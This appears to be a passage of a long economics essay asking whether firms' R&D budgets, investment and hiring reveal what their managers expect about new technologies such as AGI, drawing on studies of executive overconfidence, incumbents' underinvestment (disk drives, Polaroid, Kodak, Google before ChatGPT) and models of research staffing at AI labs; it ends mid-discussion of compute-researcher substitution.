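Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, surveyed executives, mostly CFOs, in 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011. They asked for a range for the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with a 10% chance that the return would fall below the range and a 10% chance that it would fall above. If the executives had judged their uncertainty correctly, the actual return would have fallen inside the range 80% of the time. It did so 36% of the time overall, and 59% of the time even in the calm market of 2003 to 2006.

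Executives were also overconfident about matters closer to home:

| What managers forecast | Uncertainty they implied | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-market return over one year (Ben-David and colleagues) | 80% range 14.5 points wide | 42.2 points in the historical record |
| Average yearly stock-market return over ten years (Ben-David and colleagues) | 80% range 9.4 points wide | 12.4 points in the historical record |
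| Return on their own firm's projects (Ben-David and colleagues) | Standard deviation of 5.3% | 36.5% for public companies' return on invested capital |
| Their own firm's sales growth over one year (Barrero) | Average error of 3.5 points | Actual average error of 18.3 points |

Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects, so CFOs' poor record on the market may matter even though they have no special knowledge of it. The benchmark for those projects is rough because it uses a company's overall return on capital, not the return on one year's investments. Barrero's comparison is cleaner, since he could check each manager's forecast against the same firm's sales.

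The ten-year ranges were much closer to the historical record, but this gives limited reason for confidence in long-range technology forecasts. Good and bad years partly cancel out in a ten-year average, and executives can consult many decades of stock prices, while no comparable record exists for AGI.

Executives learn slowly even when they get regular feedback. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed CFOs who forecast the market repeatedly. After a return fell outside their range, they widened the next range by about 7.5 points, but it was still 23.1 points too narrow, according to figures quoted in Benefits Canada. They could check a forecast after a year, while a manager who forecasts AGI for 2035 may wait a decade for a clear answer.

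Overconfidence weakens the last step of the inference, from what managers believe to what is true. In Pindyck's widget example, building at once made sense only above a probability of 88%. Managers whose information justified 70% might build anyway because they believed 95%, so an outsider who saw the factory go up should not adopt their probability.

Some evidence suggests that overconfident executives spend more. Ben-David and colleagues measured CFOs' overconfidence by how narrow their ten-year forecast ranges were. Firms whose CFOs were one standard deviation more overconfident than average invested an extra 0.6% of their assets a year, compared with an average of 8.7%. Investment also tended to rise after an overconfident CFO took office. Narrow one-year ranges had no significant relation to investment, and the economists could not establish that overconfidence caused the extra spending.

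An outsider who wanted to correct managers' forecasts would also need to know whether managers react too much or too little to news. American managers seem to overreact. Gennaioli and colleagues found that CFOs expected too much after profitable years and too little after poor ones. Barrero found that for each extra percentage point of sales growth in the current quarter, managers overestimated the next year's growth by an additional 0.2 points. Ma and colleagues found that Italian managers underreact. Those who had underestimated their sales one year tended to do so again the next, and managers gave the latest news about their firm's productivity less than half the weight it deserved.

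The studies differ in country, period and method, so it is hard to know which difference explains their disagreement. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that stock analysts overreact when they forecast long-term earnings growth. If managers do the same, recent successes in AI may have made their long-range forecasts too optimistic. But this evidence concerns analysts, who do not run the firms. Managers' forecast errors cost an estimated 0.65% of a firm's value in the Italian study and 2.1% in Barrero's, which is small enough that shareholders may never notice the errors.

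### Overconfident chief executives

*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005) measured chief executives' confidence by how they handled their own stock options. An executive's salary and career already depend on the company, so a cautious one will usually cash in valuable options early to spread the risk. The paper classified executives who kept such options for a long time as overconfident. On average, these executives had not gained by waiting, which is evidence against another explanation, that their large personal stakes could reflect real inside knowledge, as in Leland and Pyle's model.

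Investment rose and fell more strongly with cash flow at companies run by overconfident executives than at other companies. Malmendier and Tate attribute this to such executives' belief that the market undervalues their shares, which makes them reluctant to sell new ones. They therefore invest heavily when the company has cash and hold back when it does not. Of two equally overconfident executives, the one whose company has more cash may have a much larger budget.

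Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh found in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012) that overconfident chief executives spent more on innovation and achieved more innovation for a given amount of R&D. A large research budget may therefore partly reflect a chief executive's temperament, but that does not make it a waste of money. Optimists may be more willing to try projects that a cautious manager would wrongly reject.

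### Earnings targets and the supply of money

Managers can change a research budget for reasons unrelated to what they expect from the research. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as R&D, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project for the same reason, even if doing so slightly reduced the company's value. The executives were describing hypothetical choices, and the question grouped R&D with other spending, so the share who would actually cut R&D may be well below 80%.

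American companies must generally deduct the full cost of research from profit at once, so cutting $100 million of research raises this year's pre-tax profit by $100 million. Cancelling $100 million of chips that the company would have written off evenly over five years raises it by only $20 million. Pressure to meet earnings targets should therefore distort R&D expense more than capital spending. If a company cuts research and then narrowly meets its target, the cut is poor evidence that its managers have lost faith in the technology.

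Young technology firms' R&D budgets are often limited by the money they can raise. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, in *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), studied American high-tech firms from 1990 to 2004. At young firms, R&D rose with cash flow and with the money they raised by selling shares, while mature firms showed no significant effect. The effect on young firms was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the R&D boom of the 1990s. The boom may therefore mostly reflect investors' enthusiasm rather than what insiders knew.

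Firms with more cash may also have better prospects, so their managers might be spending more because they have become more optimistic. Gennaioli and colleagues offer some support for this. Once they included CFOs' forecasts, past cash flow explained little more of economy-wide investment plans. But their matched firms were mostly large, and they left out any that had lost money in the previous year. Brown and his colleagues found no effect of finance at mature firms, so the two studies are compatible if lack of money mainly restricts young firms. If so, budgets should follow managers' forecasts more closely at a hyperscaler than at an AI start-up that depends on its next funding round.

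### Whether insiders know more than the market

Managers risk their own money when they trade their company's shares, but not when they approve a budget. In *Information Asymmetry, R&D, and Insider Gains* (2000), Aboody and Lev examined insiders' trades at American companies from 1985 to 1997. Insiders at research-intensive firms made substantially larger gains than insiders at firms without R&D. They also profited from knowing about planned changes in R&D budgets.

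This supports the assumption behind using budgets as evidence, that managers know things about their research that the market does not. But that knowledge may be limited to things like the result of a drug trial or the size of next year's budget, so profits from such trades don't show that managers can foresee technology ten years ahead. Purchases are easier to interpret than sales, since a manager may sell shares to buy a house or to diversify.

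Investors sometimes seem slow to recognise what an increase in research implies. Eberhart, Maxwell and Siddique (2004) studied 8,313 cases between 1951 and 2001 in which firms made large, unexpected increases in R&D. In the following years, these firms had unusually high stock returns and unusually good operating performance. Chan, Lakonishok and Sougiannis, in *The Stock Market Valuation of Research and Development Expenditures* (2001), found that firms with R&D earned about the same average stock returns as firms without it. Investors may therefore value the usual level of research about right but underestimate sudden increases.

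If so, an unexpected change in a company's research budget is more informative than the size of the budget. Part of the extra return might instead compensate investors for the risk of research, which is hard to measure. Investors are also unlikely to overlook increases in AI spending the way they may have overlooked those earlier increases, because few budgets receive more attention.

### From next year's earnings to a technology ten years away

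The surveys are good evidence that managers act on their expectations. Their overconfidence probably extends to long-range technology forecasts, since it appears in their forecasts of markets, sales and projects. The numerical estimates are much harder to apply to technology.

The Duke survey asks only about the next 12 months, although investment should depend on profits over many years. Gennaioli and colleagues justified using the one-year forecast by showing that analysts expect a firm's profitability to persist. When analysts' forecast of a firm's earnings relative to its assets was one point higher for the coming year, their forecast was also 0.83 points higher for the second year and 0.73 points higher for the third. A retailer that expects a good year may reasonably expect several more, but managers who expect AGI in 2032 might forecast no extra earnings for 2027, or even lower earnings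 because they are spending heavily to prepare.

Two CFOs might both expect earnings to grow by 10% next year, even though one expects AGI within six years and the other does not expect it in his lifetime. Their forecasts would look identical in the Duke data. If the first CFO's company invested twice as much, the forecasts would not explain the difference. Long-range beliefs could therefore account for some of the roughly 96% of variation in firms' spending that one-year forecasts leave unexplained. The weak relation between one-year forecasts and spending at individual firms does not prove that spending is equally weak evidence of managers' ten-year expectations.

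To measure whether budgets follow managers' long-range forecasts, economists would have to ask managers at many companies for the probabilities, by specific dates, that a technology will arrive and that their own firm will profit from it. They would then have to track each firm's R&D expense and purchase commitments for several years. The sample would need to include companies that are losing money. A frontier lab with losses in the previous year would not have qualified for the firm-level part of the Duke study.

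## Why established firms underinvest in technologies they expect

Without surveys of managers' ten-year forecasts, the best evidence on how long-range beliefs relate to budgets comes from historical cases. In some of these, prototypes, internal studies and later interviews show what people inside a company expected, and outsiders can compare this with what the company did. The best-known cases involve incumbents, firms already earning profits from a technology that a new one may replace. Several of these firms held back from a technology that their own people expected to succeed.

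### What the incumbent has to lose

Kenneth Arrow published one explanation in 1962. Suppose an incumbent earns $100 million from its present product and would earn $130 million from a better one that replaced it. The new product would add only $30 million to the incumbent's profit, while a newcomer that had the same product and the market to itself would gain the full $130 million. Economists call the incumbent's weaker incentive the replacement effect, which *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) explains. The incumbent's managers would refuse to spend $50 million developing the new product even if they were certain it would work.

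Arrow assumed that no rival could enter the incumbent's market. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption. Suppose a rival will introduce a new product if the incumbent doesn't, leaving the incumbent with earnings of $40 million and the rival with $60 million. If the incumbent patents the product first, it earns $130 million, a gain of $90 million. The rival would gain only $60 million from the patent, so the incumbent can outbid it. Economists call this motive pre-emption. The incumbent has it here because one firm alone earns $130 million, while two competing firms earn only $100 million between them. If the new product were so good that the old one could not compete, the winner would earn $130 million and the loser nothing, so both would bid the same amount.

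Managers with the same forecast of the technology may therefore want a small budget or a large one, depending on what they expect of rivals. Let r be the incumbent's estimate of the chance that a rival will introduce the product if it does not. Without the product it expects to earn 100 − 60r million dollars, so having the product is worth an extra

130 − (100 − 60r) = 30 + 60r.

Now suppose the incumbent must spend $50 million on development before anyone knows whether the product will work, and that if the product fails for the incumbent, it would have failed for the rival too.

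| Chance that a rival would introduce a working product | Incumbent's gain if the product works | Lowest chance of success that justifies the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30 million | None is high enough |
| 50% | $60 million | 83% |
| 75% | $75 million | 67% |
| 100% | $90 million | 56% |

Managers who put the chance of success at 70% would approve the project if they thought a rival was 75% likely to enter, but reject it if they thought a rival was only 50% likely to enter. An outsider who sees no project cannot tell whether the managers doubt the technology or think no rival is close to entering.

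Incumbents can also wait and buy the technology from a rival. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the incumbent need not win the patent race if the winner can sell the patent. In his example, the patent is worth $60 million to the rival and $90 million to the incumbent, so both would gain from a sale at $75 million. If the incumbent was sure a rival would do the research, it could wait and pay that price only if the product worked, which would cost less on average than developing it whenever the chance of success was below two thirds. Such a firm might report very little R&D on a technology it intended to own, so its acquisitions would be a better guide to what it expected.

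Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the highest bidder always wins. Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) assumes, more realistically, that spending more only raises the chance of making the discovery soon. Each firm then compares the value of making the discovery with the value of continuing to search. Suppose the discovery would make the old product worthless and be worth $130 million to whichever firm made it. Continuing to search might be worth $80 million to the incumbent, which is still selling the old product, and $30 million to the rival. Making the discovery today would gain the incumbent $50 million and the rival $100 million, so the incumbent spends less, although both firms have the same forecast.

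Reinganum's result depends on how much the discovery cuts sales of the old product. According to Gilbert, an incumbent may invest at more than twice the rate of a potential entrant if the old product remains a close substitute. He also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which past research adds to a firm's chance of success. A leader's low spending might then reflect confidence, because the leader can cut its budget and rely on what it already knows, while a firm that has fallen behind spends more to catch up.

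### Disk drives

The hard disk drive industry is an unusually good test case because it replaced its main product several times within two decades. Desktop computers mostly used drives with 5.25-inch disks in the 1980s and 3.5-inch disks in the 1990s. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013) uses trade reports to track the world's manufacturers. Only about half of the incumbents ever made the next generation of drive, and those that did started about two years later than newcomers. Firms across the industry largely agreed on which products were coming, so ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the delay.

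Igami estimated how closely the two sizes of drive competed for buyers and what they cost to make. He then searched for the switching costs that best explained which firms switched, entered or left. He called this a revealed preference argument, but it differs from inferring beliefs from AI budgets because he assumed that firms correctly expected how the industry would develop and used their choices to infer their costs.

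Igami fitted the model to the industry's history, then removed one influence at a time. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of newcomers and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drive.

| Simulation | Gap |
|---|---|
| Model fitted to history | 10.3 |
| Incumbents ignore the damage to their sales of old drives | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore their effect on rivals' decisions | 16.5 |
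| Incumbents and newcomers face the same switching cost | 51.7 |

Protecting old sales explained about half of the gap, and the final version of the paper, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), raised the estimate to at least 57%. The second simulation in the table in effect splits each incumbent into a division that sells old drives and an independent venture that may make new ones. Pre-emption had the opposite effect, since incumbents would have been even slower if they had ignored their rivals.

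In the fitted model, incumbents' yearly rate of switching to 3.5-inch drives rose to 37% as 1988 approached and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the drives, and another could not expect to earn back its costs. The rate fell just as the smaller drives were taking over, because the market was crowded and not because incumbents had begun to doubt the technology.

Igami assumed that firms' expectations were correct, so his study cannot show how many incumbents misjudged the market. If some did, he would have attributed their delay to costs or to their sales of older products. His results show that firms that foresaw the change perfectly could have behaved much as the real ones did.

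### Research that produces less

Some established firms invest in a new technology and still fail. Henderson's *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (1993) studied makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that position and print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental improvements, which fits the economic theory. But when they tried to exploit a radical innovation, their research was significantly less productive than newcomers'. A reader's summary on AcaWiki adds that the established firms had also put substantial money into the new technologies.

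The two studies are compatible, even though Igami estimated that switching cost incumbents less than half what it cost newcomers. His figure for newcomers includes the cost of entering the industry. After subtracting what a firm could recover by selling out, the newcomer's cost is 0.6 on his scale, compared with 2.0 for an incumbent. He also accepted that newcomers might have been better at the innovation itself.

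In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) had already proposed a reason for incumbents' trouble with aligners. Some innovations change how a product's parts fit together but leave the parts much as they were. A firm organizes its departments and habits, such as who consults whom, around its knowledge of the old arrangement, so its engineers may not notice that the problem has changed. One of their examples is Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of aligners that held the pattern against the wafer. Canon introduced an aligner that kept the two a tiny distance apart, and redesigned the rest of the machine to suit. Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own machine.

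For inferring beliefs, research productivity is part of the marginal return, the third step between a forecast and a budget. Managers who know their laboratory is bad at the new technology have good reason to spend little on it, even if they expect it to dominate the market. Kasper's managers did not know this about their own laboratory. Its engineers had seen Canon's new machine and underestimated it, so an outsider would have been right to conclude that Kasper saw nothing important in the design.

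Incumbents that stay with an old technology are sometimes right to do so. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), Henderson described how printing circuits with light continued long past the physical limits that experts had predicted for it. A firm that did not invest in the expected successors would have saved a lot of money, though it would have looked complacent. Business histories tend to feature the incumbents that were ruined by caution, which makes caution seem a worse policy than it was.

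### Customers and business models

Clayton Christensen thought that incumbents underinvested because they focused on their best customers. His history of the disk-drive industry, *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), describes how newcomers first sold new designs in new parts of the market, then took the established markets as the drives improved. Christensen found that established firms led in developing even radical technologies when their existing customers wanted them, but fell behind on simpler products that at first appealed only to buyers they did not yet serve.

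Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, is his best example. Its engineers had built working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985. The marketing staff showed them to makers of desktop computers, who wanted more storage at a lower cost per megabyte than the small drives could yet offer. Sales forecasts were poor, and Seagate shelved the project. Makers of portable computers did want small drives, and a start-up called Conner Peripherals sold to them first. Seagate's decision reflected what its customers wanted at the time much more than what its engineers expected.

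Christensen called this pattern the innovator's dilemma, because managers can lose their company's lead by listening to good customers and funding the most profitable projects. There is little evidence that the pattern holds as a general rule. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* points out that researchers have seldom tested the theory, and that Christensen's first research was mainly on disk drives. Seagate's choice also fits the replacement effect, since 3.5-inch drives would have taken sales from its own product.

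Polaroid, the maker of instant cameras, shows why outsiders should distinguish a firm's research from its products. *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) reports that by 1989 Polaroid was spending 42% of its R&D budget on digital imaging. By 1992 it had a working prototype of a digital camera with high resolution for its time, but it did not sell one until 1996, when dozens of competitors already did. Since the 1960s Polaroid had sold cameras cheaply and made its money on film. Its senior managers expected any new product to make money the same way, but a digital camera used no film.

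Before Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001, its R&D budget suggested that the company expected digital photography to matter, but its product list suggested otherwise. Both impressions were partly right. The researchers believed in the technology and senior managers paid for their work, but the managers could not see how Polaroid would profit from it.

### Whether Kodak saw it coming

Kodak invented the digital camera and, contrary to the popular story of its bankruptcy, was warned early that the technology could replace film. Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built a digital camera in 1975. He told The New York Times in 2015 that when executives asked how long digital photography would need to compete with film, he estimated 15 to 20 years. In 1981 Vince Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, led a study that, as he recalled in *The Decision Loom* (2011), concluded that digital photography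 could replace film but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare.

These forecasts were good, and if anything Barabba's was early, because film sales did not peak until around 2000. An observer could have correctly inferred from Kodak's 1985 spending on film that its managers expected film to last another decade, but would have been wrong to infer that nobody at Kodak expected digital photography to eventually displace it.

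Kodak did act on its own forecast. It spent heavily on digital imaging, and in 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016), Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, argues that, contrary to the popular story, its managers understood the change well enough, but no digital product could have replaced what film had earned. Film was very profitable because few companies could master the chemistry of colour film. Many electronics firms could buy the parts of a digital camera and assemble them, so competition kept profits low.

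Shih had helped to run the business, so he had some reason to blame the market. But his explanation makes economic sense. Suppose Kodak earns $100 million from film, and this will fall to $40 million once any company sells good digital cameras. Kodak would earn only $10 million from its own digital cameras because it cannot keep competitors out. By introducing them, it gains $10 million if competitors are coming anyway, but loses $50 million if they are not. Its managers might be certain that digital photography will win and still have no reason to spend more than $10 million on it.

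Barabba was harsher, and thought Kodak wasted much of the decade of warning his study had provided by using digital technology mainly to improve film. Both men agree that the forecast existed, but they disagree about whether acting on it sooner would have saved the company. Kodak is therefore a poor example of a firm that didn't foresee a new technology, and it is debatable whether it failed because it acted too late.

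### Google before ChatGPT

Google is the closest parallel in AI. Its researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, but OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot built on it, ChatGPT, in November 2022. At Stanford in December 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company "for sure messed up" by underinvesting and by not taking the technology as seriously as it should have (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). He added that Google had been too scared to bring chatbots to the public because they say dumb things (quoted in Search Engine Land, *Sergey Brin*).

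At least one of Google's leading researchers expected far more from language models than the company's behaviour suggested. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer — 25 years at Google* that predicting the next word had struck him as "the best problem in the world", because it was easy to state and the web supplied almost unlimited examples. He also said that a system able to do it very well could do pretty much anything. He gave this account in 2025, after language models had succeeded, so hindsight may have shaped his memory.

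A memo Shazeer wrote inside Google is better evidence, since it predates ChatGPT. In 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena but did not release it. He responded with a memo titled "Meena Eats the World". SemiAnalysis' *Google Gemini Eats The World* reports that he predicted language models would enter people's lives in many ways and come to use most of the world's computing power. A few months after Meena, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with more than 65 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

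We can therefore infer almost nothing about Shazeer's expectations from Google's restraint. It is better evidence of what the executives who controlled the largest budgets believed, if Brin is right that they didn't take the technology seriously. But executives could hardly have acted on every confident memo. People remember Shazeer's memo because it proved right, and other Google researchers presumably made equally bold predictions about technologies that failed.

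Brin's two explanations also apply to different decisions. Doubt about the technology would explain why Google did not train much larger models sooner, while fear of embarrassment would explain why it did not release the ones it had. Executives could feel that fear however capable they expected the models to become. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson describe a similar difficulty at IBM and Microsoft in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*. A firm's old and new businesses may have to share something, such as its reputation, that each would benefit from using differently. People relied on Google for accurate answers, so a chatbot that invented facts could have damaged its search business, whereas OpenAI had no such business to damage. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told employees the company had to be more cautious than a small start-up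 because it had more reputation to lose.

The replacement effect may have mattered here too, through lost advertising. Google earns most of its money from advertisements, many of them next to search results, and someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may never see those results. Brin did not give this reason in the remarks Search Engine Land quoted, so it is inferred from Google's incentives.

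Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Its researchers' forecasts probably changed little in that time, but a rival had entered the market, so holding back no longer protected Google's old business. Executives had also learned that millions of people would use a chatbot despite its mistakes. An outsider who judged the researchers' confidence by Google's releases would have concluded that it rose suddenly in early 2023, years after Shazeer's memo.

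### How to read an incumbent's low spending

An incumbent's low spending on a technology is usually only weak evidence that its managers doubt it. Suppose that 80% of incumbents whose managers doubt a technology spend little on it, and that 50% of those whose managers expect it to succeed also spend little, for the reasons found at disk-drive makers and Kodak. Low spending is then 1.6 times as likely when managers doubt the technology as when they expect it to succeed. Someone who began with a 50% chance that the managers expected success would lower it only to 38% after seeing low spending.

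High spending by the same incumbent would be stronger evidence, because its managers would have approved the budget despite the threat to their existing profits. On these figures, believers are 2.5 times as likely as doubters to spend heavily (50% against 20%), so high spending would raise the estimated probability of belief from 50% to 71%. The managers might still be responding mainly to a rival, since R&D races can push firms to spend more than their forecasts justify.

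The percentages are invented, and realistic ones would depend on the firm's position. An outsider cannot infer managers' forecast from low spending if the managers would have spent little whatever they believed. This was true of incumbents when no rival could enter, and of late arrivals in disk drives because too many firms had already entered. It is also true of a firm that can wait and buy a successful start-up, or one whose laboratory cannot do the work.

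Low spending reveals more about a firm's beliefs when a capable rival is close and the firm has the money and skills to respond and would keep much of the profit if it did. If such a firm still does nothing, it probably doubts the technology, though it may doubt only that it can make money from it, as Polaroid's managers did. This inference applies only to the people who control the budget. In 2020, Google's spending on chatbots would have given a fair idea of its executives' views of them, but a very poor idea of Shazeer's.

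## Why hiring responds weakly to what managers expect

Hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic might seem a better guide to managers' beliefs than an incumbent's budget, because neither company has a film or search business to protect. Some people argue that managers who expected a breakthrough would hire many times more researchers to reach it sooner, so ordinary growth shows that a lab's managers do not expect one.

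### How many researchers a lab should want

Economists use a research production function to describe how results depend on the number of researchers. In a simple version, L researchers produce results in proportion to L<sup>λ</sup>, where λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to double its results.

Let V be the value that managers place on one unit of results, and w the yearly cost of a researcher. The lab's gain is VL<sup>λ</sup> − wL. As with machines in the investment rule, it is highest when the last researcher adds exactly w:

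λVL<sup>λ−1</sup> = w, which gives L = (λV/w)<sup>1/(1−λ)</sup>.

Suppose λ is 0.5, a researcher costs $1 million a year and V is $20 million. The first researcher adds $20 million, but the hundredth adds only about $1 million, so the lab should hire 100. If V doubles to $40 million, it should hire 400.

Diminishing returns explain why the lab stops at 100 researchers, but they do not make its hiring insensitive to beliefs. Headcount varies as V<sup>1/(1−λ)</sup>, and that exponent is never below 1. Even if λ were 0.1, so that ten times as many researchers produced only 26% more, doubling V would still slightly more than double the number the lab wanted. Diminishing returns therefore do not rebut the hiring argument, and something else must weaken the response.

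One reason is that V usually changes less than managers' belief in a breakthrough. Suppose half of V comes from ordinary product improvements and half from the chance of a breakthrough. If managers double their estimate of that chance, V rises by only 50%.

### Diminishing returns in practice

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains one way research differs from manufacturing. A company that builds a second copy of a factory can make twice as many goods, but a second research team may only repeat the first team's discoveries, which adds almost no value.

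Economists do not agree on a value for λ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) used 1 in their main calculations and checked the results at 3/4. They also pointed out that λ may be lower in the short run. Researchers would probably duplicate more work if an industry tried to double its research within a year than if it did so over decades. The short-run value applies here because the hiring argument is about a sudden surge.

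Bloom and colleagues mainly studied how much progress a given amount of research produces as a field matures. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. They divided chip companies' R&D spending by the pay of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Progress did not speed up, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Depending on whose research they counted, the fall across the industry ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold. Research productivity also fell in medicine and in work on crop yields, and at more than 85% of the firms in a broader sample.

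Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in their title. It points out that chips became about 32 million times as dense over 25 doublings, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first. On that view, it is unsurprising that the latest one took more researchers. The objection is about what should count as a constant amount of progress, and companies still had to employ the extra researchers to keep density doubling on schedule.

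Chip companies increased their research by about 7% a year for more than four decades, while chip density grew at a constant rate. An outsider who took the larger laboratories as a sign that managers expected faster progress would have been wrong every year. These figures do not measure λ, because ideas can become harder to find even if researchers never duplicate each other's work.

### When researchers are scarce

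The lab in the example could hire its 400th researcher for the same pay as its first. In reality, a lab that wants many more experienced researchers has to offer more money. Economists measure how scarce workers are with the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage by which the number available rises when pay rises by 1%. To employ L researchers, the lab must then offer pay proportional to L<sup>1/ε</sup>. Putting that into the condition for the last researcher changes the result to

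L ∝ V<sup>1/(1−λ+1/ε)</sup>.

When λ and ε are both 0.5, the exponent falls from 2 to 0.4. The table shows the effects of doubling V when λ is 0.5.

| Elasticity of supply (ε) | Rise in staff | Rise in pay per person | Rise in total payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply at the going rate | 300% | 0% | 300% |
| 2 | 100% | 41% | 183% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 74% | 130% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 88% | 113% |

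When researchers are scarce, managers who double the value they place on research increase their staff by only about a third, while their payroll more than doubles. An outsider who looked only at headcount would miss most of the change in how much managers value research.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American wage data to show that when the government spent more on research, a significant part of the money went into higher wages, because the supply of scientists and engineers responds little to pay. The effect was strongest in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50% too high. Anyone who treats growth in a lab's payroll as equal growth in its research can make the same error.

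The right value of ε depends on who is hiring. A single lab can recruit from its rivals, so it may face a fairly elastic supply of researchers, and its headcount may grow quickly if its managers become more optimistic. But recruiting from rivals doesn't increase the total number of researchers, and training new ones takes years, so if managers at all the labs become more optimistic at once, they mostly bid up researchers' pay.

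One lab's optimism can also reduce hiring at other labs. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column on Goolsbee's paper, quotes his example of computer manufacturers that receive no government money but must pay their engineers more because the government has raised the going rate. Similarly, an AI lab might hire fewer people than planned because a rival has driven up salaries, even though its own managers' forecast hasn't changed.

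### What colleagues cost one another

Researchers on the same project have to tell each other what they are doing. Suppose each colleague takes up a fraction k of a person's working time. In a team of n people, each has n − 1 colleagues, so the team gets through

n(1 − k(n − 1))

people's worth of work. If k is 0.001, a colleague costs each person about two and a half minutes in a 40-hour week. That sounds trivial, but output peaks at about 500 people, who together do the work of 250. A team of 900 would do the work of 91.

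Beyond the peak of 500 researchers, adding another does more harm than good, however valuable the results are. Managers stop somewhat short of 500 because they have to pay salaries. A higher value of results (V) therefore moves them closer to 500 but never past it.

| Value of one person's undisturbed work, relative to pay | Best size of team |
|---|---|
| 2 times | about 250 |
| 4 times | about 375 |
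| 10 times | about 450 |
| 100 times | about 495 |

Managers who came to think that research was worth ten times as much might therefore enlarge a team of 450 by only a tenth.

In 1975 Fred Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Part of his reasoning, according to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), is that the burden of communication grows with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Newcomers also take up the time of the people who train them.

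Later studies have supported a weaker version of Brooks's law. Tarek Abdel-Hamid simulated software projects in the 1980s and found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. In 2014 Didier Sornette and two colleagues reported that open-source projects became more productive per person as more people contributed. But two years later Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer studied 58 open-source projects and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. Open-source contributors choose their own tasks and often work for free, so neither result transfers directly to a lab that assigns people to a project.

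Large teams may also produce a different kind of work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it built on. Small teams produced more disruptive work, and large teams more often developed existing ideas. Much of the difference remained when the researchers followed the same people from smaller to larger teams.

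Citations are a rough measure of originality, and people may choose a small team because they already have an unusual idea. Still, the finding fits the recent history of AI. The paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, while OpenAI credited hundreds of people with GPT-4, a much larger system built on that design. Managers who thought AGI required one more idea like the transformer might reasonably assign only a small group to look for it.

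Some work also has to happen in sequence. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of proposing, building and testing improvements. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, even an unlimited staff could finish it at most ten times as fast. This limits how many researchers a field can use at any moment, although better tools can raise the limit. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If he is right, the shortage explains more of the weak response in human hiring than the need to work in sequence does.

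### Researchers without machines

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a recruit with no compute may add little. How much they add depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. A good researcher might learn from ten small experiments what a careless one learns from a hundred, but some ideas work in small tests and fail only at full scale.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. This is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, so a lab can largely make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are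 complements. At zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, and got two incompatible results. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. Their alternative estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

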